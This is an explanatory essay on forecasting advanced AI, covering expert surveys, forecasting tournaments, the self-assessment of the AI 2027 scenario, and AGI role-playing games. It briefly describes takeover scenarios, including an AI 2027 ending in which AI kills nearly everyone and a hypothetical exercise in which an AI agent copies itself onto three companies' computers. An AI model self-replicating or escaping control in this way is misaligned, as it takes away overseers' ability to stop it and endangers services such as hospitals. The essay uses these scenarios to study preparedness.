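AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), her team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the team analysed 1,580 responses. It collected them in December 2024, before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and published the results in September 2026.

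Grace's team asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. In 2016 that year was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

The team also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2098, which is 56 years after the 2042 median for tasks. It is hard to see how both dates could be right, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 round the gap was even wider, with medians of 2047 and 2116. The team says the reason for so large a gap isn't clear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, that they can't imagine a machine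 doing. Anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 leaves out part of what the researchers said.

Researchers gave an average probability of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Wording seems to matter less here. Grace, defending the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, points out that four versions of the question have produced similar answers. This suggests that researchers weren't just reacting to one phrase, though their answers could be consistent and still wrong.

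Some critics think surveys shouldn't ask the question in this form. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey. He objects that the survey didn't specify what the AI could do, how it would cause extinction or when. Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider the danger a concern.

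People can also give a danger a substantial probability without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. The two results are compatible. Many voters likewise expect AI to cause extinction but leave it off their list of important issues.

The sample is another problem. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace's team used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

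### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly about world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

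The Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the people. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

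Newspapers can easily misreport the 2050 figure, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. So the date by which agreement is as likely as not falls somewhere between the two, perhaps around 2057. (This treats the medians as if one person had given them all.)

In the summer of 2025, the Institute also asked superforecasters and experts how important AI would be by 2040. The superforecasters' most common answer was that it would be like a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, but nine months later it was a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rating rose too, but only half as much as the superforecasters' average.

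### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events over the following years and decades. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

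| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that in 2022 would have got all of them wrong. Together they therefore provide little more evidence than one big surprise would. Multiplying their likelihood ratios (21.4/9.3 and so on) would make them about 65 times more probable on the experts' view than on the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

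The experts were about as accurate as the other group across the resolved questions, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, sixty times the actual figure. The results contradict both the view that experts always underestimate technological change and the view that they always overestimate it.

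Individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, because people's individual errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares don't. If each person's error is typically of size $\sigma$ and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts typically misses by

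$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose each forecaster's date for AGI is typically off by 20 years and the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3. The average of ten forecasts is then typically off by about 12 years, and the average of 1,580 by about 11. After the first ten, adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, but adding people who would make different mistakes could help more.

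Some newer forecasts already look too cautious. In the 2026 survey, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. At the slower of METR's two growth rates, a doubling every 196 days, AI would go from 1.5 hours to eight by about August 2027. The 2030 forecast therefore assumes a slowdown, though an expert might have good reasons to expect one.

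The experts also disagree widely with one another. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, one quarter of the experts put it at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. If mathematicians confirm the proof, and the panel's rules count one that a person and an AI found together, the question will have been settled about 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

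### Marks for *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It is a detailed story, told mostly month by month, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and people stay in control.

In early 2026 the authors compared the story's first months with what had happened. They judged that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The story has AI overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. The delay could also grow, because in the story AI speeds up its own development, so a slow start would slow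 later progress too.

Few people who write about the future check their predictions this openly, and the authors reported an error that made their story look too fast. But they graded their own predictions, and someone else might have counted different ones or judged the vaguer ones more strictly. The predictions for 2025 were also the least controversial. Someone who expected AI to keep improving and stay under human control could have accepted most of them, so their success does little to support either ending.

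### From next year to 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Their short-term accuracy therefore didn't help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

This isn't surprising, because pessimists and optimists about 2100 often have similar expectations for next year. Suppose that in 2022 one person gives AI a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, another gives it 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first then gives humanity about a 99.1% chance of surviving the next three years, and the second gives it almost 100%. Three years without extinction therefore favour the optimist by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.01.

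Forecasters therefore need earlier events that would distinguish between the two views, and these are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be easy to check, but it will partly depend on Bostrom's definition of AGI, and it won't show whether AGI is dangerous.

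A forecaster's short-term accuracy supports the parts of her long-term forecast that rest on the same considerations. If she was badly wrong about how fast AI would improve between 2022 and 2025, she has reason to revise her predicted date for AGI. Her opinion about whether a superintelligence would obey people may rest on different considerations, and the test scores in the tournament would not show whether it was right.

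### Games about the future

Some groups try to substitute for the missing experience by having people act out the arrival of AGI. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. As AI grows more powerful, they decide what to research, what to keep secret and whether to cooperate, and a facilitator tells them the results. People from government, industry and universities have played it.

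Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described in 2024 what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the players made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 similar exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and collected comments from more than 100 people. A writer working alone has to decide what both the American president and the head of an AI company would do. In an exercise, different people make those decisions, and they may do something the writer would not have thought of.

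One objection is that players learn the designers' assumptions. If the rules let players reach AGI within an afternoon and reward whoever gets there first, players will race to build it. A facilitator who watches this happen 43 times sees that people respond to rewards, which she probably already knew, but she doesn't learn whether real research can go that fast or whether the first country to build AGI would gain anything.

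The objection is weaker when players do something that the rules didn't encourage, because that behavior comes from the players. Designers can also change an assumption and run the game again. If players still struggle to keep their agreements when AI progresses at half the speed, the difficulty probably doesn't depend on the speed.

A single game can reveal a gap in a real plan. Suppose officials act out a morning on which an AI agent has copied itself onto the computers of three companies. The interior ministry waits for the companies to switch their computers off. The companies' lawyers wait for an order from the ministry, because a hospital uses the same computers, and nobody knows which minister can give one. This confusion about who is in charge is real, and the government can fix it no matter how unlikely the invented scenario is. A player might also suggest something no one had considered,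 such as paying the companies to keep a spare system ready for the hospital.

No number of games can show how likely a catastrophe is. If 30 out of 43 games ended in disaster, that wouldn't mean the real risk was 70%, because the games aren't a sample of possible futures. The designers could raise or lower the share of disasters by changing a few rules. Players also know that the game will end the same day and that nobody will die if they take a risk.

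Players may still feel that they have lived through something, and that feeling can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein say that fire captains learn partly from virtual experience, including fires they have only imagined. This helps because the captains already know how real fires spread. Players in a game about superintelligence get their feedback from made-up rules, so they could become confident in mistaken judgments.

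Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. He got plenty of feedback, but it was misleading. Similarly, a minister who has won three simulation games by racing ahead of China may trust her instincts about AGI more than she should. Finding out whom to call when a data centre's power must be cut would be a more reliable lesson from the same exercise.
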